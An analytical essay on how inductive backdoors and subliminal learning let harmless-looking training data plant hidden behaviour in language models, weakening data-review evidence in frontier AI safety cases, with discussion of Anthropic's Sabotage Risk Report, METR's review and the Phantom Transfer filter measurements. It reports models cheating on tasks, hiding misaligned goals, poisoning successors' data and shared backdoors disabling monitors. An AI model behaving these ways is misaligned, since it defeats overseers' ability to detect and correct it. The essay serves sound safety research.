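# How inductive backdoors weaken data-review evidence in AI safety cases

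## Safety cases, training-data review and inductive backdoors

An inductive backdoor is a hidden conditional behaviour that a language model learns by generalising from training examples that each look harmless. The behaviour and the trigger that activates it never appear together in the data. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) introduced the term. Developers defend the safety of their models partly with data-review evidence, which comes from having people or software inspect the training data or from knowing that the data came from trusted sources. This evidence is weaker if harmless examples can teach a harmful behaviour, and how much weaker depends on the argument it supports.

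### Safety cases

That argument is usually a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and the regulators of high-rise buildings have since adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their policies for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

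*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four components: an argument, evidence, an objective and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, "the system is safe enough". A report that the developer followed a standard or ran the best available tests does not meet it. "We reviewed the training data" also describes only what the developer did. A further inference is needed to reach a conclusion about how the model behaves, and inductive backdoors undermine that inference.

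A common notation shows the steps in a safety case by splitting it into claims, arguments and evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as a statement about the world, such as that a model has no hidden harmful behaviour. Evidence is data that supports a claim, and an argument is the inference that connects evidence to a claim, or a lower claim to a higher one. Evidence often supports a claim only with the help of a side-claim. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has successfully tested an emergency protocol for taking a dangerous system offline. The test supports the claim that a real shutdown would work, but only if test conditions resembled real ones, so the developer has to write that assumption down and defend it.

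A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, or a step in the argument, of a safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a worked example about cyberattacks, recommends making defeaters explicit, because they show how the case could fail and where it needs mitigations. Barrett and colleagues sort them into three types, which look like this for a data review:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself. A tester gets the model to show the hidden behaviour.
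- An undermining defeater attacks the quality of the evidence. The reviewers read one row in ten thousand, or nobody knows what their filter misses.
- An undercutting defeater grants the evidence and attacks the inference from it. The reviewers read every row, every row was harmless, and the model may have the behaviour anyway.

Inductive backdoors are an undercutting defeater. A developer therefore cannot answer them just by showing that the review was thorough.

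How much inductive backdoors weaken a safety case also depends on what the developer is trying to prove. In an alignment safety case, the developer argues that the model will not try to cause harm. In a control safety case, the developer argues that safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model did try. (Feakins and colleagues use "alignment safety case" more broadly, for the whole recent literature on frontier AI, including control cases.) Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a similar choice in its 2024 sketches of future safety cases. A developer could show either that evaluation and monitoring hold up against a model with a motive to undermine them, or that the model is aligned enough not to attempt it. The absence of hidden tendencies is close to the main claim of an alignment case, so a weakness in data-review evidence affects that claim almost directly.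 A control case relies less on the data because it assumes that the model may be hostile.

In their criticism of this literature, Feakins and colleagues argue that developers tend to call a model safe because tests of the finished product found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. Choosing and checking training data is part of a model's development, so there is good reason to want data-review evidence in a safety case and to want it to carry weight.

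### What a data review consists of

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, then use post-training to shape it into an assistant. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A fine-tuning set may be short enough for one person to read in an afternoon, but a pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to read, so reviewers combine several methods.

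Sampling is the review method that takes the fewest resources. Reviewers inspect rows drawn at random and extrapolate to the rest. Keyword filters search the whole dataset for listed words or strings, and statistical filters look for rows that are unusual in some measurable way, such as improbable wording or heavy repetition. A model judge is a language model that reads rows or whole datasets and flags those that seem harmful or suspicious. Human readers are slower and usually see only a sample or what the filters and judges have flagged. Source checks examine the text's origin rather than its content. They rely on provenance, a record of where data came from and every change made to it, and on chain of custody, a verifiable record of who held and altered the data from collection to training.

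Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is one example of what developers publish about their training data and its review. Anthropic trained the model on public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It cleaned the mixture using methods that included deduplication and classification, and says it conducts "due diligence" on the data. Deduplication removes repeated documents, so it doesn't address a behaviour spread thinly over documents that all differ. The card also lists a training-data review among the primary behavioural evidence for its alignment assessment, along with reports from pilot use and an automated behavioural audit. The automated audit is a form of alignment audit, which examines a trained model's behaviour or internals for hidden or harmful tendencies. A data review examines what went into the model rather than the model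 itself, so it supports conclusions about the model only indirectly.

Two rates measure how well a review works. The detection rate is the share of bad items it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean items it flags. An item may be a row, a sample or a whole dataset, so a rate means little unless the report says which. Both rates can change considerably with what the reviewer knows. An informed reviewer, human or model, is told in advance which hidden behaviour to look for, but a developer checking real data normally has no such hint.

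### From clean data to a clean model

When a review finds no bad examples in the training data, the developer wants to conclude that the model has learned no harmful behaviour from it. The argument is roughly that the reviewers searched widely and carefully enough to have missed few bad examples, if any, and that a model needs bad examples to learn a bad behaviour.

Most questions about a data review concern its coverage and accuracy, such as how many rows it covered, which filters it used and whose judgement it relied on. The assumption that a bad behaviour needs bad examples is a side-claim in the sense of Barrett and colleagues. It is easy to leave unwritten because it seems like common sense that a model trained to imitate text would need something to imitate.

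The value of a clean review as evidence can be measured by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean review if the model has a hidden behaviour divided by the probability if it has none. If bad behaviour always needed bad examples, and reviewers never missed one, a model that had learned a hidden behaviour from the data could not receive a clean review, and the ratio would be zero. The ratio would be one if data that plants a behaviour looked exactly like data that does not, and a clean review should then change nobody's mind. Real reviews fall between these extremes, at a point that depends on the kind of behaviour.

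### Conventional backdoors

The assumption mostly holds for a conventional backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) describes the simplest version, in which an attacker adds a trigger to some of the training examples and replaces their correct outputs with the one the attacker wants. After training, the model behaves normally on ordinary input and gives the attacker's output when the trigger appears. The first demonstration in deep neural networks used an image classifier and digital stickers on stop signs.

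Early attacks on language models used a fixed string as the trigger, often a meaningless one, which a keyword or statistical filter has a fair chance of catching. Attackers have since moved to triggers that consist of a concept or a sentence structure, which no list of words covers. They also use clean-label attacks, in which every altered example carries a label that a human checker would accept as correct. These refinements lower the detection rate, but the training data still contains examples that pair the trigger with the attacker's desired output, and a good enough review could find them.

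No data review, however good, can rule out interference with the training procedure. Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, where the attacker changes only the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker changes the training procedure and hands over a finished model.

### Inductive backdoors

An inductive backdoor takes away the demonstration. The model infers trigger and behaviour by generalising, because the pair never appears in the training data.

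In an invented, harmless example, a fine-tuning set contains recipes for every month from January to November, all using produce that is in season in New Zealand. No recipe mentions New Zealand, the southern hemisphere or December. When a user asks the fine-tuned model for a December menu, it suggests cherries, whereas before fine-tuning it suggested root vegetables. December is the trigger and the summer menu is the behaviour, and no row contains both. A reviewer who checks each recipe for something objectionable will pass all of them, though one who thinks to ask about hemispheres will see the pattern within a minute.

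Models can infer facts that their training data only implies. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) includes a test in which a model trains on statements about where an anonymised city lies relative to other cities, and then has to name the city. A companion test asks the model to describe an anonymised Python function after training on its inputs and outputs. Researchers call this ability out-of-context reasoning, since the model combines facts from separate training examples. The paper also reports that success comes and goes between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining, so what a model infers from the same dataset may change from one checkpoint to the next.

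Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors alongside a wider phenomenon, weird generalization, in which training on narrow data causes a broad, unexpected change in behaviour. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) summarises their best-known example, in which a dataset of outdated bird names led a model to adopt a nineteenth-century persona. Such a change needs no trigger, so a tester can notice it by chance in ordinary use. An inductive backdoor is conditional, and a tester who never supplies the trigger sees a model that behaves normally.

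### Implied content and statistical traces

Harmless-looking data can carry a behaviour in two ways, and the word "hidden" tends to blur them.

With the recipes and the city, the examples together imply something that none of them states. The information is in the meaning of the text, so a reader who asked the right question could in principle recover it.

Data can instead carry a trait as a statistical trace. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through model-generated data that does not mention it. Ye and colleagues list earlier cases, including one in which a model that liked a particular animal or tree generated number sequences, and a model trained on them acquired the same preference. Other datasets of this type passed on misalignment, a general tendency towards harmful conduct. Thinking about the numbers will not reveal the animal, because the trace lies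 in the relative frequency of outputs, not in what they mean. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) reports a proposed explanation, that data from a teacher model encodes a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that shifts its behaviour when added.

Strictly speaking, only implied content creates an inductive backdoor. A statistical trace involves no induction from what the examples say, and the trait it transfers need not have a trigger. Both can produce bad behaviour without a bad example, so reviewers can't infer from clean data that the model is clean. Better-informed reviewers may catch implied content, but they can't catch a statistical trace by reading the data. For a trace, the useful evidence is the data's provenance, especially which model generated it and what that model was like.

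Sorting a real dataset into one class or the other can be hard. Ye and colleagues show a model that responded to criticism with repetitive apologies after training on everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress. The tone of the answers may imply an anxious speaker, or the effect may be purely statistical. Theorists also disagree on the mechanism, with some explaining such effects by the persona that the data makes likely and others by the geometry of model internals. Reading the data helped only a little in practice. Machine-learning researchers who tried to name a behaviour that such datasets induced were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing.

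Emergent misalignment is a milder problem for data review than inductive backdoors, although the two are often discussed together. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it harmful in conversations unrelated to code. The breadth of this effect surprised researchers, but a reviewer who knows security can flag the insecure code.

### Planted and accidental effects

Someone with access to a training set could plant an inductive backdoor deliberately. Ye and colleagues searched for ordinary-looking datasets with unwanted effects and kept 6,575 of them. The same kind of effect also arises without an attacker. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset looked like ordinary post-training material, but after deployment it turned out to have made the model more dishonest. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*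 mentions a similar case, in which well-meant training to make models warmer and more empathetic unexpectedly made them sycophantic and substantially raised their error rates.

Those two accidents changed behaviour generally, but accidental effects can also be conditional. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction asking for an unwanted trait during training, in the hope that the model won't show the trait once the instruction is removed. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the method created "surprising backdoors" in one experimental setup. The unwanted behaviour returned under several kinds of system prompt, the text that sets a model's role before a conversation. Another setup produced no clear new backdoor beyond what the model already did before fine-tuning. The comparison with the original model is necessary because a prompt can bring out behaviour that fine-tuning did not introduce.

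Trust in a supplier is a reason to think that nobody tampered with the data, but it doesn't rule out accidental harm. A perfect chain of custody for the business-skills dataset would presumably have confirmed that nobody had tampered with it, and the model would still have become more dishonest.

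## Finding where a safety case relies on its training data

A developer rarely puts all its claims about training data under one heading, so a reader needs a method for finding them. In Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, statements that depend on the data appear in a footnote about reward scoring, a paragraph about test questions, a passage on how a model might corrupt its successors, and an appendix about trust in monitoring software.

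A reasonable start is a keyword search for "data", "fine-tuning", "synthetic", "filter", "contamination" and "poisoning", which will find most of the explicit statements. "Environment" belongs on the list too. In reinforcement learning (RL), where a model learns by trial and reward, an environment is a task plus the code that scores attempts at it, and it can shape the model as much as text does.

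The search will miss sentences that rely on the data without mentioning it, such as "we used our standard training process" or "the model closely resembles its predecessor". A reviewer can catch these by taking each statement that the conclusion needs and asking whether it would be in doubt if somebody had slipped a few thousand unknown documents into the training set. If so, the statement relies on the data. Footnotes and exemptions, such as a rule that lets small updates skip testing, need the same check.

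### Five claims in one sentence

Suppose the search turns up the sentence "We reviewed all the fine-tuning data, which came from trusted suppliers." A reader can conclude from this that the model is safe only if five claims are true.

| Claim | What has to be true | What "reviewed" adds | What "trusted source" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record is complete | The list covers everything the model learned from, including rewards and text written by other models | Nothing about data that nobody listed | Nothing about sources that nobody listed |
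| The origin is as stated | Each item came from where the record puts it | A little, if a reader notices text that doesn't fit its supposed source | Some support, if somebody checked the source and didn't just name it |
| Nothing was altered | The model trained on what the source supplied, apart from recorded changes | Some support, if reviewers read the final version | Some support up to delivery, none after it |
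| The content is acceptable | No item contains or teaches something the developer would reject | Direct support, limited by coverage and detection rate | Indirect support from the supplier's reputation |
| The effect on the model is acceptable | Training on the data produces no harmful behaviour | None, unless bad behaviour needs bad examples | None, since a careful supplier can deliver data with unexpected effects |

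The claims about completeness, origin, alteration and content describe the dataset, while the claim about effect describes the model. "Reviewed" and "trusted source" can therefore each support only some of the dataset claims, and not the claim about effect. All the dataset claims can be true even when the data creates an inductive backdoor. In the recipe example, the list of recipes is complete, they came from the stated publisher, nobody edited them and each one is fine, but the model still suggests cherries in December.

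Splitting the sentence also shows whom to ask about each part. An engineer can compare the list of datasets with the files the training code loaded. A supplier can confirm what it delivered, and a reviewer can explain which rows they read and what they were looking for. None of them can vouch for the data's effect on the model, because that requires training a model on the data or testing one already trained on it.

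### The scope of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic argues in the report that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic excludes threats in which intentional harm by people plays a central role. That probably rules out a backdoor planted by an outsider who later supplies the trigger, so the report's conclusion shouldn't count as evidence that such an attack is unlikely. The report does cover harmful tendencies that the model picks up by accident.

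Planted backdoors appear in the report as caveats. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards may work less well against poisoning by a competent human adversary, because the poisoned data could contain detailed instructions on what to do and how several copies of the model should coordinate. It adds that the model would still have to adapt to circumstances the attacker hadn't foreseen. For government use, Anthropic finds it hard to rule out backdoors fully because it sees too little of that use to test the model under realistic conditions. It has seen no successful attack of this kind and thinks one is unlikely.

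The main argument concerns coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful goals that a model pursues consistently across many situations. Anthropic claims that its standard training is unlikely to produce such goals, that its alignment assessment found none, that the model could hardly have hidden them from that assessment, and that the model's limited abilities make ambitious sabotage difficult under the existing safeguards. The first claim, which Anthropic lists under "prior expectations", depends most on the training data.

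*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is an outside check by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. METR reviewed the text it received on 11 February and then a revised version of 3 March. It saw the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and asked the company more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but this power led to only one redaction, the rewording of a minor point. METR agreed with the report's overall conclusion and with its claim about prior expectations, but objected to several steps in the argument.

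### Prior expectations

Anthropic supports its prior expectations with arguments from experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and its own attempts to create misaligned models.

The argument from experience starts with Claude Opus 4.5, which customers and Anthropic's staff had used widely, including for high-stakes work, without seeing warning signs of coherent misaligned goals. Opus 4.6 resembles it in training and capability, so Anthropic thinks the newer model is very unlikely to have such goals. This is evidence about the effect of training, since people could observe a model that a similar process produced. But it applies to the new model only if the new data resembles the old in the respects that matter, and nobody has a list of those respects. Anthropic notes that data poisoning could substantially change a model's alignment from one version to the next, even with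 no change in training practices. It has measures against this, but writes of poisoning and other deliberate sabotage of training that "we cannot rule them out definitively".

METR had a different reason to doubt that the two models were similar. It thought changes in scale and training, which Anthropic had described to it privately, and its own measurements made the models plausibly too different for the older one's behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one. METR rated this a minor issue. Other readers can't judge this for themselves because Anthropic redacted an appendix passage comparing the models.

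Anthropic argues that its RL environments are too narrow to reward power-seeking significantly. It had no crisp definition of "narrow", so it asked Claude Opus 4.5 to score each environment from 0 (no concern) to 100 (highly concerning). The model had extensive information about how each environment worked, including the full training codebase. Anthropic told it to look for goals that extend broadly into the real world and for tasks in which gaining power or resources would help to earn reward. No environment scored above 18.

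In terms of the five claims, this is a content review by an informed reviewer, with unusually good coverage. METR learned privately that the grader had failed to run on 4% of environments, and that a basic check by people at Anthropic had found those environments no more worrying than the rest. With this and other information, METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor, but it still wanted the instructions to ask more explicitly what each scoring function rewards. For important reviews like this one, it recommended using several different language models, ideally with human checks on their judgements, in case a single model colludes or misses something. It also recommended red-teaming the scan by deliberately trying to get something past it.

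That last recommendation matters most for the maximum score of 18, because Anthropic's footnote gives no score for an environment deliberately built to be bad. The maximum is reassuring if Opus 4.5 would give such an environment 90, but it means very little if Opus 4.5 would give it 20.

The scan also addresses only part of the problem, because its instructions concern incentives within individual environments, while an inductive backdoor comes from what examples imply together. The scan gave its highest scores to maths problems whose prompt used inoculation prompting, the method that produced surprising backdoors in one setup of *Inoculation Adapters*. This overlap may be a coincidence, since the footnote doesn't explain the scores and the instructions didn't cover conditional behaviour.

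METR's February review made the broader objection that Anthropic had based its central argument about prior expectations on misalignment that arises in RL, when misalignment could plausibly arise in pretraining or in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers. METR rated the objection significant but dropped it after Anthropic revised the report. It still matters for anyone working from the February text, because a scan of RL environments doesn't cover a fine-tuning set of harmless-looking questions and answers.

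The remaining argument draws on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. Anthropic found that small modifications to its normal training didn't readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. One such model misbehaved in some settings but not others, and models trained to lie about certain subjects usually admitted it under pressure. In another project, researchers used heavy-handed methods to give a model a hidden objective, then had to train it further and intensively to stop it from confessing.

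These experiments give direct evidence of how the training data affects the model, so they are more useful here than reviewing the data again. But they were designed to test whether the model has a consistent goal. Bad behaviour that appears in one setting but not another counts as reassuring in this argument because it suggests that the model has no overall plan, even though a backdoor could produce the same pattern.

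### The data review and other statements about data

Anthropic describes its data review most plainly when discussing whether Opus 4.6 could poison the training data of later models. Developers use existing models to write and edit training data, so a misaligned model might use that access to give its successor harmful goals that appear only in certain circumstances. Anthropic cites three factors that mitigate this risk. It rates the model's apparent lack of motive as strong, data review as moderate, and the better audits it expects in future as weak.

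The review consists of "a limited set of automatic filters" that Anthropic runs over "much, but not all" of its training data, plus regular manual spot-checks. A footnote here marks text withheld to protect intellectual property, so the public version doesn't identify the filters or the share of data they cover. Anthropic expects the review to catch most attempts to put egregiously harmful data into fine-tuning, and attempts to put large amounts of suspicious data into any stage of training. It adds that this isn't enough to rule out the risks.

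That is a careful statement about content, with an admitted gap in coverage. But "egregiously harmful" and "suspicious" both describe only data that looks wrong to a filter or a reader. Anthropic's account of the saboteur's task has the same limit. The model would have to add enough poisoned data to change its successor, while keeping each example subtle and the total amount of visibly suspicious data small. Those aims conflict if more poisoned data means more suspicious text, but much less if every example looks harmless.

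Anthropic does consider the possibility of poisoning too subtle to detect. It cites research on emergent misalignment and says it doesn't currently expect such data to cause acute harm by this route, because the poison "would struggle to compete with ordinary training" on any significant quantity of clean data. The report's whole answer to subtle poisoning depends on this claim about the data's effect. METR commented in February that Anthropic hadn't spelled out the reasoning and that the statement wasn't obviously true. METR dropped the comment after the March revision. Whether clean data dilutes the poison enough to prevent such harm is an empirical question that a data review can't settle.

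Even in March, METR found a significant weakness in the argument about poisoned successors, although it mostly agreed that the risk was small. Anthropic relied on its alignment assessment to show that the model lacked a motive, but METR didn't think that assessment was sensitive enough to provide strong assurance. So the strong factor on Anthropic's list is less secure than it looks, and the argument depends more on the moderate one, the data review.

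Other statements about data concern what the training set leaves out. Anthropic says it didn't train on any of the data or specific scenarios from its alignment tests. It did include some model-generated data on milder problems such as sycophancy, but none on the gravest behaviours it tests for, such as sabotaging research or government decisions. The public test sets it used contain canary strings, unique markers that let a developer find and exclude a document. The reliability of these statements depends on how accurately Anthropic recorded what went into training. An appendix to the same report says that Opus 4.6 did well on a 2025 mathematics competition without writing out its reasoning, which Anthropic attributes to leakage of the benchmark. This doesn't contradict the earlier statements, because the competition wasn't one of the alignment tests, but test material had still reached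 the model.

One footnote states where some of the training data came from, which is rare. Early in its training, Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had themselves learned from transcripts of still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic mentions this because Opus 4.6 might have inherited the habit, making its reasoning less candid. The ancestry matters for other traits too, because subliminal learning could pass them on through the transcripts. Somebody who knew only that reviewers had approved the transcripts would not know to ask about the earlier models.

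A developer's record of training can also contain errors the developer doesn't know about. Anthropic states in its February report that it doesn't train models in ways that would directly incentivise their reasoning to appear in any particular way. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* lists Opus 4.6 among the models for which Anthropic accidentally did something close to that. Graders that should have scored only the model's answers and actions could also see its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI had made the same mistake with some recent models. Presumably Anthropic didn't know of its error when it wrote the report. Nobody could have found the error by reading training examples, because the fault lay in what the graders saw. A complete record therefore has to cover how rewards were calculated,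 as well as the training text.

### Context-dependent misalignment

Inductive backdoors are a form of context-dependent misalignment, in which a model adopts a dangerous goal in a narrow set of interactions and does nothing to advance or hide it elsewhere. Anthropic describes its case against this kind of misalignment as "somewhat weaker" than its case against coherent goals, because that case depends more on which scenarios the testers happened to try. Anthropic knows of no way to rule out new misbehaviour in untested scenarios, and expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be especially hard to catch.

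Studying a model's internal workings doesn't fully make up for the limits of data review. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks studying Opus 4.6 this way. Anthropic thinks they would probably have found a misaligned goal that was active in a broad range of contexts, but doesn't think they would likely have found one that was inactive in the contexts they studied.

Anthropic therefore assumes that Claude Opus 4.6 may have rare, undiscovered forms of context-dependent misalignment, including in settings that matter for sabotage, and relies on safeguards to contain them. A company that cites the report as evidence that the model has no backdoors would be making a claim that Anthropic declined to make.

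METR was more sceptical than Anthropic about what the alignment assessment could detect. It said it was "uncertain" whether the model could hide misaligned goals, and listed misbehaviour found in other testing. For instance, while measuring the length of task the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for Opus 4.5, although its infrastructure and checks differed between the two. It also wrote that it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the model hadn't already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. That record is good evidence about common situations, but weak evidence about a trigger that no user has yet supplied.

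These limits also apply when Anthropic extends the argument to later models. For a new model fine-tuned from the same base by similar methods and at a similar scale, Anthropic suggests that a lighter audit might be enough, with only three kinds of evidence: automated auditing, a training-data review and a test of covert sabotage. It would also exempt very small "patch" runs, which use less than 5% of the fine-tuning compute of a model it has already evaluated, if it had good reason to expect no substantial change in the behaviours that matter. The amount of compute doesn't show what the data teaches, so that reason would have to come from the data or from experience with similar data. A developer who relied on the exemption should say which.

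Anthropic also lists circumstances that would cast doubt on the report's conclusions for later models, including a sharp rise in capability, a new audit finding and heavy reliance on Claude by a major government. The list does not include the discovery that somebody had tampered with the training data, though this would immediately undermine the argument from experience.

### Data claims in other developer documents

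Earlier Anthropic documents add little about training data. Anthropic's 2024 sketches of future safety cases concern a hypothetical model, so they aren't evidence about any actual dataset. They are still useful for judging data reviews carried out by a model, because in the scenario developers can't rule out that the model is able to deliberately underperform on tests or undermine monitoring. If such a model had screened its own training data or its successor's, the screening would need separate support before anyone could rely on it. Anthropic's pilot sabotage report of summer 2025 included the condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, which METR wanted restored in the Opus 4.6 report. That condition concerns deployment and bears only indirectly on training data.

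The review has a larger place in more recent documents, such as the Opus 4.8 system card. In a separate commitment, Anthropic says it will check a representative sample of post-training data and rewards against Claude's Constitution, its published statement of the values and character it wants the model to have, and describe the process in its risk reports. Including rewards improves on reviewing only text. The commitment is otherwise modest. It covers post-training but not pretraining, starts with the main production models, and aims to find "egregious inconsistencies" of kinds "that Claude itself can detect". It therefore amounts to a claim about the content of a sample, not about the data's effect on the model, and the detection rate has yet to be established.

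OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, after a summer of security incidents involving its agents. The company wants structured safety documentation to be required before any frontier RL run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation. They apply to RL training but not to deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

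Some of the proposals concern data directly. OpenAI recommends that developers use AI agents, manual review and quality checks to clean up training datasets, and that they avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks. Both measures support the content claim. Another proposal would prevent the fault that Redwood described by keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders. The Indian Express also reports a recommendation to store transcripts of agents' activity where nobody can rewrite them. This is meant to make incident investigations reliable, but if a developer later trains on those transcripts, it would also help to show that nobody had altered them.

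The proposal most relevant to provenance treats models as sources of data. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, describes a guideline that developers should be able to identify every downstream use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as generating data or grading answers, so that they can undo its influence. This goes further than asking whether a supplier is trustworthy, because developers can lose trust in a model after it has already written part of a training set. A record of each model's uses would let them find the affected data, including text that looks harmless and would pass any content review, but the record alone wouldn't show whether that text had changed the model trained on it.

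By November OpenAI was using safety cases in its own work. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, it depends heavily on sandboxes during research to restrict what a model can reach, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. A safety case based on these restrictions depends less on the training data, at least until the model moves into wider use and preventing harm depends more on alignment.

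Outside assessors are also beginning to examine OpenAI's training evidence. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will assess four claims, including that "training did not incentivize subversion", which closely resembles Anthropic's claim about incentives. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to relevant training data, records of interventions in training, and selected models and checkpoints. Apollo will publish a report on training incentives that includes the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

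If OpenAI decides which data is relevant, Apollo's findings on incentives will depend on that selection being complete. thezvi welcomes the programme but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. This matters for data claims because an assessor who can look through the training records freely would find it much easier to notice a missing dataset.

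### Data evidence in a control safety case

A control safety case can still rely on data-review evidence, even though it already allows for a hostile model. The safeguards often include a second model that monitors the first, and the developer has to give some reason for trusting the monitor. That reason can include a review of the monitor's training data, which may not appear among the claims about the first model.

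Under Anthropic's arrangements for Opus 4.6, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 checks at least 10% of the code edits and commands that the company's coding tool produces for most employees. It flags roughly 10,000 items a week, and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then removes common false alarms. Anthropic trusts its evaluator models mainly because people have spent dozens of hours reviewing their output, and partly because Opus 4.5 has behaved as expected in real use. This is good evidence that the monitor usually works, but it would not reveal a monitor that fails only on a particular trigger, unless that trigger happened to occur in the material people reviewed.

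The danger is greatest when a model and its monitor share training data, because they may then share a backdoor. Anthropic argues that a prompt that triggers misbehaviour in one copy of Opus 4.6 would not easily spread to hundreds of others, since the copies can communicate only through plain-text channels that monitors and employees watch. METR replied that the same prompt might plausibly work on the monitors too. The input that turns the model hostile would then also disable the monitor. A developer who relies on a monitor should therefore make the five claims for its training data as well, and state how much of that data the two models share. Using monitors from different developers would reduce the overlap, though perhaps by less than hoped if they all learned from the same public web pages.

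Training data also affects how well the untrusted model can evade its monitor. Anthropic says it did not train Opus 4.6 directly to look good to its monitors, although language models did grade some of its ordinary tasks using different prompts. This statement supports the control argument, because a model that had practised against its monitor would be harder to catch. But it relies on the training record being complete, and the accidental grading of chains of thought shows how such a claim can be unintentionally false.

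Some safeguards don't depend on training data. For example, a model can't use a network connection that doesn't exist, whatever it has learned. But after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. If language models do that monitoring, the safety case also needs evidence about the monitors' training data.

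## Measuring what a data review can detect

Anthropic expects its data review to catch most attempts to put egregiously harmful data into fine-tuning, but it gives no figure for "most". Without a figure, a clean result is hard to interpret. A reviewer who notices nine bad datasets in ten and a reviewer who notices none could both read the same 50,000 rows and flag nothing. Telling them apart requires secretly giving both reviewers some data with known faults and counting how many faults they find. The test also needs clean data, since a reviewer who flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

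Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, made the most thorough published measurement of this kind for data whose rows look harmless.

### Filters with and without inside knowledge

The researchers started from Alpaca, a public dataset of about 52,000 instructions with answers, used to train models to follow requests. They replaced the answers with short ones from a model that had a hidden bias in favour of one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that a keyword list or a model judge linked to the target. The remaining rows looked like data for training a model to answer briefly, and included temperature conversions, one-line definitions and corrected sentences. Models trained on them still tended to name the target when asked for their favourite religion, president, leader or country.

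In their main comparison, Draganov and colleagues used two kinds of filter, each in a basic and an informed version. The word-frequency filter flags a row if it contains a word that is much more common in the suspect dataset than in a reference dataset. The basic version used ordinary Alpaca answers as its reference, with a threshold that would flag about 5% of rows in another ordinary dataset. The informed version used a clean twin of the suspect data, which differed systematically only in lacking the hidden liking.

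The other filter was a model judge, GPT-5.1-mini. The basic judge read up to 1,000 rows, described anything that looked like poisoning, and then checked every row against that description. Its instructions warned that somebody might have tampered with the data, so even this judge had some help. The informed judge received a full account of the attack, including the target and examples of what might reveal it, which real reviewers would almost never have.

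The researchers also ran the filters on other kinds of bad data to check that the filters worked at all. The table shows the share of bad rows each filter caught, except in the last line, which shows false alarms.

| Dataset | Version of the filter | Word frequency | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional backdoor with a fixed trigger word | Basic | 100% | 100% |
| Hitler persona | Informed | 100% | 100% |
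| Israeli dishes | Informed | 0% | 100% |
| Two sets with coded answers | Informed | Not tested | 100% |
| The researchers' own four sets | Basic | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| The researchers' own four sets | Informed | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |
| Clean version of their own data (false alarms) | Basic | 3.6% | 7.8% |

The Hitler and Israeli-dishes sets come from Betley and colleagues' work on weird generalization. In the coded sets, which the researchers rebuilt from an earlier paper, ordinary-looking answers to multiple-choice questions carry a hidden message. A stronger judge, GPT-5, working with the codebook, removed all the coded rows and kept all the ordinary ones.

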